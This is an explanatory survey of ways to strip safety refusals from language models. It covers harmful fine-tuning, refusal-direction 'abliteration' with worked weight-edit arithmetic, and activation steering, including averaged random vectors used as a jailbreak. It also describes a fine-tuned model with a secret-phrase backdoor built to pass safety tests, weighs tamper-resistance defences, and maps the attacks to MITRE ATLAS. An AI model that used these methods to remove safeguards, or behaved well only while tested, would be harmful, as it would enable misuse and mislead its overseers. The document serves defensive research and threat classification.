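Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories based on what the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score, before and after training.

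| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 with no toxic content, designed to weaken refusal | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting figures vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each set. For the ten examples without toxic content, the table shows the highest result from several training lengths.

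Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama 2. The models' developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make them safe, and Qi and colleagues inferred that this work had changed the models only fairly superficially.

The last two rows are in some ways more awkward for developers. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, which people use to make models more helpful, yet training on them still removed some of the refusals. The researchers suggest that the new training may undo part of the safety training by changing the same weights. Alternatively, helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a model trained only on helpful answers becomes more likely to help with any request.

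The GPT-3.5 results are weak evidence about what a customer could do on a service today, because they concern one commercial model and the checks its provider had in 2023, and OpenAI heard about them before publication. The Llama 2 results don't depend on a provider's checks. The GPT-4 scores for both models show that they complied with harmful requests, but not that their help would have worked.

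### How the safety gap grows with size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tried to measure willingness and knowledge together. Their "safety gap" is the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards.

To measure this directly, they would have needed realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. They knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used two substitutes and multiplied them:

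effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability after removal − capability before removal

Accuracy is measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are generally harmless but cover knowledge related to dangerous work. The researchers took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so the test measured knowledge even in a model that would otherwise refuse. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers, and there were 283 such questions for biology.

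In the main case study, researchers fine-tuned five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous biology questions, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy on the biology benchmark rose with model size, from around 55 per cent to about 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely affected it.

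The gap grows with model size because larger models contain more knowledge, even when fine-tuning removes the same amount of refusal. Suppose, using invented rates, that the smallest and largest models both answer 4 per cent of dangerous questions before fine-tuning and 90 per cent afterwards. The small model's capability rises from 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.022 to 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495, a gap of about 0.47. The large model's rises from 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034 to 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, a gap of about 0.73.

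A developer who tested only the original models would have missed this. Those models scored below 0.05 at nearly every size because refusals hid what the larger models could do. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

The measure is rough. With four choices per question, a model that knew nothing would get about 25 per cent right, so if it answered every dangerous question its "capability" would be 0.25. Correcting for guesswork would put the smallest model's knowledge at about 40 per cent and the largest's at about 80 per cent, a wider gap than in the raw scores. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones that stand in for them, in which case the measure is too high. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), warns that such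 small training sets may not bring out everything a model can do, so the measure could also be too low.

Fine-tuning also reduced the models' abilities somewhat. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' written answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', although larger models lost less. The multiple-choice results did not show this decline. Removing refusal by editing the weights, without training, largely avoided it.

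The gap also grew with size in a second model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Two families is a small sample, and neither had safeguards built to withstand retraining. But the finding that refusal training hides knowledge without removing it fits the 2023 results well.

### Who changes the model, and who can watch

The same fine-tuning can happen in three different situations, and a defender's options depend almost entirely on which one it is.

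**A customer misuses a fine-tuning service.** The provider receives the training examples, runs the training and hosts the finished model, so it can step in at each stage. Qi and colleagues tested several of the possible defences.

The provider can check the fine-tuning examples, but OpenAI's check let all 100 harmful ones through. A better filter was clearly possible, because GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, gave every one of them the worst score. However, GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples without toxic content.

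The provider can add its own examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples, the share of answers with the worst score fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent before fine-tuning.

The provider can also test the finished model, but a customer can train it to pass. The researchers trained a model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2 per cent of the test requests, but to 63.3 per cent when they added a secret phrase to the same requests. A provider that didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

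The provider can still intervene while the customer is using the model. Retraining doesn't disable the provider's filters, and the provider can still close the account. Attackers have also kept improving their methods. Dombrowski and colleagues cite 2024 research in which combining fine-tuning with jailbreaks removed safeguards more effectively.

**When someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy of a model,** nobody else sees the training examples, the training or the finished model. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse harmful requests, controlling it with filters and monitors, and restricting who may use it. Only the first two are part of a downloaded copy.

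Some researchers have therefore tried tamper-resistant training, which aims to make the weights hard to retrain. In one approach, the developer trains the model with later attacks in mind, looking for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Qi and colleagues mention early work that did this with smaller models. Dombrowski and colleagues call two more recent methods, TAR and RepNoise, relatively brittle. They didn't test either method, but cite a 2024 study in which small differences in the training settings were enough to remove supposedly resistant safeguards. Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn.

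The developer has to anticipate the attack before releasing the model, while the attacker can keep trying new settings on a private machine for as long as they like. Partial resistance is still worth having, because a safeguard that a specialist can remove may stop someone with less skill or money, but it would be unwise to rely on it to stop every attacker.

**A well-meaning developer can weaken the safeguards by accident.** Qi and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high-school pupils and assumes it will still refuse harmful requests. Nobody has attacked the model, but the developer may then publish it or offer it through an API, where a malicious user can find it.

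Accidental loss of safeguards is the easiest case to defend against, because the person doing the training wants the defences to work. Adding 500 refusals to the Alpaca examples reduced the share of worst-scoring answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent. With 1,000 refusals the share was 22.1 per cent, and neither amount restored the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Testing the model before and after training would at least have revealed the problem, since nobody was trying to hide it.

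### The ATLAS entries

A 2025 survey found that ATLAS did not cover adversarial fine-tuning, but MITRE's release 2026.07 covers it in at least three entries. A fourth entry, on training data, is related closely enough for an analyst to consider.

| Entry | Tactics | Platforms | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | Demonstrated | Access control, clean training data, model validation, code signing, dataset records, test attacks |
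| Generative AI (AML.T0016.002) | Resource Development | Enterprise | Realized | Limited release, guardrails, alignment |
| LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | Generative and Agentic AI | Realized | Guardrails, guidelines, alignment, test attacks |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Persistence | Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | Realized | Limited release, access control, clean training data, model validation, list of components, dataset records, test attacks |

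(For Poison AI Model, the release has six mitigations, one more than PromptRiskDB lists.)

MITRE's description of Poison AI Model includes further fine-tuning as a method, so fine-tuning that removes safeguards fits the technique in that respect. The effects MITRE describes, which are changes limited to particular categories, topics or facts, or a general decline in performance, fit less well. They suggest a victim whose model is malfunctioning, but someone who has removed the refusals from their own copy has a model that does more of what they want.

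Generative AI is a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities and covers attackers who obtain a model to help with their work. MITRE notes that people may fine-tune models to remove alignment and guardrails, which produces "uncensored" versions. MITRE lists the platform as Enterprise, presumably because it was thinking of the system that the attacker will go on to attack. An analyst who filters the catalogue for techniques involving generative AI will therefore miss this entry.

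In its LLM Jailbreak entry, MITRE uses "jailbreak" more broadly than most people do. The term covers modifying a model's weights as well as prompting, and the entry lists fine-tuning to reduce refusals as one approach. But the four mitigations all deal with prompts. Guardrails block harmful inputs, guidelines tell the model to refuse, alignment steers it away from unsafe prompts, and test attacks try different kinds of jailbreak prompt. None of them includes protecting the weights or checking whether someone has retrained them.

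The Realized label on that entry has the same problem as the one on Manipulate AI Model: it covers methods with very different records of use in real attacks. In MITRE's case study of Storm-2139, a group that used stolen credentials to sell access to Azure OpenAI accounts, the jailbreaking consisted of rewording prompts until they got past the filters. The incident is real, but it isn't evidence that anyone retrained a model.

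MITRE's Training Data Poisoning entry covers fine-tuning data and mentions unsafe behaviour as a possible result. It describes an attacker who gains access to someone else's training pipeline or plants a bad dataset for others to use. A customer who uploads their own examples is using the service normally, although the description's opening words are broad enough to include such a customer.

If the person shares the fine-tuned model, the sub-technique Models (AML.T0115.001), under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, also becomes relevant. It covers altered versions of legitimate models that attackers publish to compromise other people's systems. It would suit a model with a hidden fault, but it is a rather poor fit for one advertised as uncensored, because the people who download that model are getting what they asked for.

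### Two codings of one event

Suppose a customer uploads a few dozen examples to a fine-tuning service, gets back a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and asks it to write malware. The provider closes the account and asks two analysts to record the event using ATLAS.

Two analysts read the entries carefully and classify the attack differently, and neither makes a mistake. One considers the change to the model. Training changed its weights, and Poison AI Model lists fine-tuning as a method, so she records AML.T0018.000 and chooses AI Attack Staging as the tactic. Her colleague considers the customer's aim, which was to get output that the model was supposed to withhold. LLM Jailbreak describes that aim and also lists fine-tuning, so he records AML.T0054 and chooses Defense Evasion.

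Classifying the attack as Poison AI Model or as LLM Jailbreak leads to different advice. MITRE links Poison AI Model to cleaning the training data and validating the finished model, but not to guardrails. Of these three measures, it links LLM Jailbreak only to guardrails. The provider needs all three, since Qi and colleagues got harmful training past the data checks and showed how a model could behave well in a test.

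The analysts could record both techniques, as ATLAS case studies routinely list several. The provider would then get the advice for both. But anyone counting incidents would count one act by the customer twice, as a poisoned model and as a jailbreak, while a second provider might count the same conduct once. The two companies' figures would be comparable only if they had agreed on a counting rule, and the entries don't include one.

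### Is changing one's own copy only preparation?

An experienced user of ATT&CK might say that the downloaded copy poses no real difficulty. Both catalogues already have a Resource Development tactic for work done out of the victim's sight, and MITRE puts uncensored models there. The catalogue can record the preparation, and the defender can deal with the attack that follows.

This answer works well when an attack on a computer system follows. If someone uses a retrained model to write phishing messages to a hospital's staff, an analyst can record AML.T0016.002 followed by Phishing (AML.T0052). The hospital can train its staff to recognise such messages, as MITRE recommends, and it hardly matters to the hospital how the model lost its refusals.

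Attack-technique catalogues fit less well when the person wants the model's output itself, such as instructions for making a poison, because no attack on a computer has to follow. MITRE's nearest entry is External Harms (AML.T0048). In its case study of the distillation of Claude, MITRE uses the sub-technique Societal Harm for the risk that models without safeguards will assist cyber operations, disinformation and surveillance. An analyst could do the same here, but MITRE describes External Harms as the abuse of access to "a victim system", and there is no victim system when a person fine-tunes their own copy of a model.

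Resource Development still seems the best of the 16 tactics for retraining a downloaded copy, so the objection is right about where the act belongs. But the existing entry covers obtaining a model, and retraining one is closer to Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017), whose only sub-technique covers developing attacks on AI. A second sub-technique for removing a model's safeguards would give the act its own number without implying that a victim could have detected it. Developers could use it to decide what to test before publishing weights, and websites that host models could use it to describe what people upload.

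### The four questions

Several entries cover deliberately removing safeguards by fine-tuning, but none is specifically about it. The four techniques under AI Model Access, an earlier step in an attack, cover the inference API, products built on a model, the physical environment and full access to the weights. None quite fits a customer who can retrain a model without seeing its weights. Accidental removal has no entry, which is reasonable because the catalogue lists things attackers do.

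The entries don't separate attacks that need different defences. Poison AI Model covers an intruder who alters a company's model, a customer who retrains a hosted one, and a person who changes a private copy. LLM Jailbreak covers both retraining and prompting, although a provider would look for retraining in training files and for prompting in conversations. By Strom and colleagues' test for ATT&CK, retraining to remove safeguards should have its own entry, which should probably list retraining through a fine-tuning service and retraining a downloaded copy as separate forms.

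The usual aim is to get answers that the developer meant the model to withhold, and the tactics fit this aim unevenly. For a customer of a fine-tuning service, Defense Evasion comes close if the model's refusals count as a defence, though MITRE defines the tactic as avoiding detection by security software. Persistence also partly fits, because the retrained model stays compliant from one conversation to the next. Neither tactic fits a person with a private copy well, because that person doesn't need to evade anyone or maintain access to someone else's system.

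MITRE's advice is useful to a provider but scattered over several entries. Its advice on validating models concentrates on backdoors, data leakage and adversarial influence, whereas a provider would first want to know whether the model still refuses what it refused before. The clearest warning about losing those refusals is in the description of a mitigation, Generative AI Model Alignment, where MITRE says that fine-tuning can remove earlier alignment and recommends a comprehensive plan for testing the updated model. This is good advice for a well-meaning developer, but no technique leads the developer to it.

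Two of the three mitigations under AML.T0016.002 are relevant to a downloaded copy. One is to limit the release of models, which for an open-weight developer means publishing less or nothing. The other is to align models so that they resist attempts to remove their safety behaviour. This requires tamper-resistant training, but the methods Dombrowski and colleagues discuss are not yet reliable enough.

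## Editing refusal out of a model's weights

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without retraining it. They find the component of the activations associated with refusing, then change the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. The method requires examples of harmful requests, but no harmful answers. Its users call it abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

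### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and selected one refusal direction.

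When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model answered many harmful requests that it had refused before. When they added the direction, models refused harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous". Together, the tests showed that the direction was both necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

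The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which may not be what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent something like "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name.

### The same change in two places

Call the direction r and scale it to have length one. Call the activations h. The dot product r·h, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how much of h lies along r. Removing that part leaves

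h − (r·h)r

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then r·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of h along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r with this result is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result has no part along r.

An attacker can do this subtraction every time the model runs, or once on the weights. Suppose a layer with the weights in the middle column below received the numbers (1, 1) and produced the activations (2, 1).

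| | Original layer | Edited layer |
|---|---|---|
| First row of weights | 1, 1 | −0.8, 1.6 |
| Second row of weights | 3, −2 | 0.6, −1.2 |
| Activations for (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0.8, −0.6 |

Applying the same formula to each column of the original weights gives the edited weights. The first column, (1, 3), has a dot product of 3 with r, so it becomes (1, 3) − (1.8, 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6). The second, (1, −2), has a dot product of −1 with r, so it becomes (1.6, −1.2). The edited layer produces (0.8, −0.6) without any subtraction while it runs.

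This works for every input. A layer with weight table W turns an input x into activations Wx. Replacing W with W − r(rᵀW), where rᵀW lists the dot products of r with the columns of W, changes the activations to Wx − r(r·Wx). This is the formula above with h = Wx.

In a real model, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. If no part of the model can add anything along r, the total never contains r. Arditi and colleagues therefore treat the weight edit and the activation edit as equivalent, and take their results for the activation edit as results for the weight edit too. Refusal removal is one attack that can be made on either the weights or the activations. The model gives the same answers either way, but only the weight edit changes the file on disk.

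Removing one direction from a layer with only two activations removes half of what the layer can express, but a model with a width of 4,096 keeps 4,095 directions, which may help explain why these models stayed capable. For the largest model in each family, Arditi and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and misinformation, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

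The edit didn't always work on its own. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 22.6 per cent when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 79.9 per cent when it didn't. A company that serves the model controls the system prompt, but someone with a private copy can leave it out.

### Safeguards built against retraining

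In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether tamper-resistant safeguards also withstand attacks that involve no training. The two main safeguards were TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

The researchers edited out refusal directions. They also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In their main result, success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. For editing alone, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model before and after the edit.

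| Test set | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

Prefilling on its own was much weaker on this model and never raised the rate by more than nine points.

The success rates for editing were scored in a way that favours the attacker. The researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. Against SEAM, one version picked at random succeeded only 4 or 5 per cent of the time, but the rate was between 69 and 95 per cent when they used separate requests to choose five good versions. An attacker with a private copy of the model can run that kind of search, so the scoring method weakens the result less than it first seems to.

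The results for TAR are harder to interpret. TAR started at 29 per cent on HarmBench, so the "below 10 per cent" figure doesn't apply to it. The paper also gives two figures, 33 and 77 per cent, for what appears to be the same test after editing. TAR's resistance also came with a lower MMLU score, 47.4 per cent compared with 68.0 for the ordinary model.

Even so, the results for SEAM show that a safeguard against retraining may do very little against editing. Kuo and colleagues argue that both safeguards hinder one way of removing refusal but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

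### Very large models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for larger models. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one standard procedure to 24 open models with 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. They wanted a model that would help with authorised security testing but still refuse other harmful requests.

The largest model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the researchers' own prompts, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 per cent. It still refused every request for explicit content and between 44 and 88 per cent of requests in four other areas. The effect was smaller on prompts from public test sets, where its refusal rate for cybercrime requests fell from 88 to 51 per cent.

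The procedure failed completely on two other models, Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, but removed refusals in every area from some smaller ones. Size did not predict the outcome, though the type of safety training and the architecture were better predictors. In the largest models, refusal was spread over more layers than in the models Arditi and colleagues had studied.

A very large model is therefore not necessarily easy to edit, but its size should not be treated as protection. Hadetskyi and colleagues used the same settings for all 24 models so that they could compare them. An attacker can adapt the procedure to the model, so resistance to one fixed procedure is limited evidence of safety.

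The single-direction account in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* now looks like a good first approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found families of directions able to control refusal and a separate direction for recognising harm, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it.

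### What the edit changes besides refusal

A person who wants a model's help with a terrorist attack needs it to answer correctly as well as comply. Counting refusals measures little about whether its answers are correct, and may even overstate how readily the edited model complies.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for the individual neurons (units in a layer that each produce a single number) behind refusal. They found about 50 among the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Switching these off changed the form of the response to 80 per cent of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with disclaimers. More often, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical.

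A test that searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted many of those warnings as successes for the attacker. Hadetskyi and colleagues used this kind of phrase-matching, so some of the drop they measured may be a change of wording. Answer length may matter too. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues cut answers off after 60 tokens and counted 12 of 14 previously refused requests as answered.

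The neurons also varied by model. Switching off the equivalent neurons had some effect on refusal in Gemma 3 but none in Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. An attack on a few neurons in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, propose measuring several things at once. Their protocol, published in May, asks:

- how often the model refuses legitimate security tasks
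- how often it attempts them
- how well it does them
- how well it does ordinary tasks
- how often it complies with harmful requests outside the permitted work

They tested it on small models with several methods, including fine-tuning and editing activations. The table gives averages for three Qwen models before and after activation edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Refusal of security tasks | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
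|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

In the last row, removing a random direction reduced refusals of legitimate tasks as much as removing the refusal direction did, so that drop can't be attributed to the refusal direction. Removing the random direction didn't increase unsafe compliance, so the increase after removing the refusal direction can be attributed to that direction. However, the harmful set had only ten requests, and the largest model had 3 billion weights.

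The edit can affect decisions unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited models from two families on decisions that the originals never refused. In both families, the edited models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer hedging words. Their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, even though the same publisher had edited both.

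Removing refusals also doesn't reliably make a model better at attacking computers. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, compared ordinary DeepSeek and GLM models with versions that other publishers had labelled as edited. They used two sets of tasks that involve real software flaws. The DeepSeek versions didn't differ clearly on either set. The GLM versions tied on one set, but on the other the edited version completed 36 of 120 tasks and the ordinary version completed 22. The researchers could not trace the extra successes to fewer refusals. They also warn that a publisher's label doesn't prove that removing a refusal direction was the only change to the model.

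Together, these studies suggest that editing often makes a model more willing to give harmful help while preserving most of its knowledge. They don't support the stronger claim that an edited model is identical to the original except that it no longer refuses.

### The ATLAS entries

MITRE cites the paper by Arditi and colleagues in two ATLAS entries. In one, Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), MITRE cites it to support a remark that attackers may use "targeted manipulations to bypass refusal". This describes the method accurately but omits how it works.

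LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) also covers the edit, but MITRE cites the paper there as an example of "fine-tuning to reduce refusals", while Arditi and colleagues present their method as an alternative to fine-tuning. The method belongs under the next item in MITRE's list, "targeted model editing", where MITRE instead cites a paper about changing the facts a model has stored. A developer who relied on the citation might look for protection against retraining, which is the protection that failed in SEAM's case.

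Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers direct changes to weights, so it fits the attack when the attacker edits weights but not when they edit activations. An analyst would therefore have to classify two equivalent edits differently. That is defensible for a company that serves a model, because comparing files would reveal only the weight edit.

The most surprising omission is in Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), where MITRE doesn't mention that attackers could change their copy of the model. The entry describes exactly the access an editor has, but MITRE lists only two uses for it, crafting inputs that will mislead the model and verifying an attack offline. In both, the attacker studies a copy to attack a model that someone else is running.

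An entry about access needn't list everything an attacker might do with it, but MITRE does list uses, and it already notes in the LLM Jailbreak entry that weight manipulation applies when an attacker has full access. A sentence in AML.T0044 pointing readers to LLM Jailbreak and Poison AI Model would make the connection.

### A separate entry or one procedure among many?

Strom and colleagues would ask whether editing needs to be detected or mitigated differently from fine-tuning. It doesn't when an intruder has altered the model a company serves, because the company can detect either change by comparing the model file with a reference copy and fix it by restoring the original.

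Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to train the model to resist the edit. Kuo and colleagues also designed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates the edit during training and penalises harmful answers from the edited model. In a further experiment on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, they measured success on BeaverTails, in per cent, after each kind of attack.

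| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 99 |
| TAR | 50 | 83 |
| ART | 77 | 65 |
| TAR and ART | 43 | 67 |

ART helped against editing but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped against both, but more against fine-tuning. TAR did far better against editing in the earlier table, so its figures depend heavily on the set-up. None of the combinations brought the success rate near that of an unattacked model. A developer would still need to train and test against each kind of attack separately, which is a good reason to give editing its own entry.

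The case for giving the refusal direction its own entry is much weaker. Attackers can remove one direction or several, or switch off a group of neurons, and researchers keep finding more variants. A developer would respond to all of these by simulating edits and testing the edited model. Giving each variant its own entry would lengthen the catalogue without giving defenders much new to do. It makes more sense to have one entry for editing safeguards out of a model, with removing the refusal direction as one procedure under it.

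Such an entry could also include a check that wouldn't work for fine-tuning. In the worked example, the edit changed the first column of weights by (−1.8, −2.4), which is −3r, and the second by (0.6, 0.8), which is r, so every change lies along the same direction. A website that hosts models could, in principle, subtract an uploaded model's weights from the original's and look for this pattern, which ordinary fine-tuning would rarely produce. Rounding would blur the pattern and an attacker could disguise it, so the check would be better at sorting openly shared models than at catching someone trying to hide the edit.

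### The four questions

Two ATLAS entries include direct weight changes, so the catalogue covers this edit but does not give it its own number. An analyst who starts from Full AI Model Access would not find the edit.

The entries don't separate editing from fine-tuning, a distinction that matters to anyone publishing weights but makes little difference when the victim is a company serving a model. ATLAS partly separates the weight-level form of the attack from the activation-level form, because its Poison AI Model entry requires a change to the weights.

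The tactics fit weight editing no better than they fit retraining. AI Model Access describes how the attacker got the weights, and AI Attack Staging implies a later attack on another model. Resource Development is still the closest fit for a person editing a private copy.

MITRE's advice to align models so that they resist tampering is sound but too general to act on. A developer could make it specific by trying several methods of editing out a model's refusals before release, then measuring the edited model's refusal, harmful compliance and ability. If an edit works, the developer can still delay or restrict the release. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer change the copies or enforce MITRE's guardrails on them.

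## Steering a model's activations while it runs

In steering, the program that runs a model changes the model's activations and leaves the model file and the prompt unchanged. Developers and researchers mostly do this for harmless reasons, such as controlling the model's writing style. But steering can also stop a model from refusing requests, sometimes unintentionally.

### Adding a vector

In its usual form, steering replaces a layer's activations h with

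h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, scaled to length one, and the number α sets the strength. The later layers use the altered activations. In the small layer with four weights, subtracting 2 from the first activation was enough to make the model answer, which corresponds to v = (1, 0) and α = −2.

Removing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, takes away however much of it each input contains. This simple form of steering instead adds the same amount every time, so the attacker has to choose a strength. The model still refuses if the strength is too low and produces nonsense if it is too high.

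One way to get a steering vector is from contrasting texts, using the same averaging and subtraction that gives a refusal direction. To make a model write in bullet lists, a developer uses pairs of texts that differ only in whether they have bullets. Another way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few "features" at a time. This limit tends to make each feature match a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Each feature has its own direction, which someone can add to the activations. An attacker can also search for a vector by trial and error, keeping whatever makes the model comply.

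A layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model, produces 4,096 activations for each token, so a steering vector for that layer takes up only about 8 kilobytes. The program adds the vector after multiplying by the weights, so the weights don't change. If it stops adding the vector, the model goes back to normal.

An attacker can also make steering permanent. Some layers have a bias, a stored list of numbers that the layer adds to its output, and adding αv to the bias has the same effect as steering at that point. This changes the model file, so it is a weight-level attack. If the layer has no bias, the attacker can add one, which changes the model's architecture. A catalogue that sorts attacks by what the attacker changed would list steering at runtime, editing a bias and adding a bias separately, even though the arithmetic is the same.

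### Random and harmless directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether steering weakens refusal even when nobody chose the vector for that purpose. They used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, all of which the models refused without steering. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People who checked its work found that 94 per cent of the answers it had labelled harmful were in fact harmful.

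The researchers set the strength of the added vector as a multiple of the average length of a layer's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B they mostly used 0.75, so the vector was three-quarters of that average length. This is a large change, but it lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than 1 per cent.

With 1,000 random directions, Llama complied 4.6 per cent of the time on average, and the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 complied 3.8 per cent. Llama's rate ranged from 13 per cent for fraud and deception to 0.1 per cent for sexual content.

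Directions with a known, harmless meaning did no better. The researchers tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder built for Llama by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models. The average was again 4.6 per cent. Some of the most effective features stood for "brand identity" and for verbs that express possibility.

Of those 1,000 features, 817 got the model to answer at least one harmful request. The count is high mostly because each feature was tried on 100 requests. A feature with an independent 4.6 per cent chance of success on each would succeed at least once about 99 per cent of the time. For a defender, it matters more that success on one request did little to predict success on others. Even the most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100, so a provider couldn't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a handful of requests.

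An attacker can do much better by averaging random vectors that work than by picking one at random. Korznikov and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on one request, for a bomb-making tutorial. They tried random vectors on it until 20 had made the model comply, which typically took 100 to 500 attempts, and then averaged those 20. On the other 99 requests, the averaged vector raised the success rate about fourfold across the models tested. The rate rose from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent for the 7-billion-weight Falcon 3. It reached 50.4 per cent for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, about twice the rate with random vectors, but the method worked less well on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

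Averaging probably helps because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. What the successful vectors share adds up, and the rest largely cancels out. With 20 vectors, the shared part can be about four and a half times as large, relative to the whole vector, as it is in a single one. The attacker needs to be able to steer the model and read its replies, but doesn't need the weights, examples of harmful answers, or knowledge of what the shared part is.

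### Steering combined with jailbreaks

Steering can also make ordinary jailbreak prompts more effective. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors made from contrasting texts on six models from three families. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of harmful requests without steering and to 42 per cent when steered towards "self-awareness". Combining this steering with simple jailbreak prompts raised the figure to 80 per cent.

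*Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors made from harmless data for everyday purposes, such as getting a model to produce JSON, a standard data format. The vectors weakened refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models. Attackers who could only send prompts succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time when they adapted those prompts to the steered model. A company could therefore weaken its own safeguards by steering for tidier output, and any customer could exploit the weakness.

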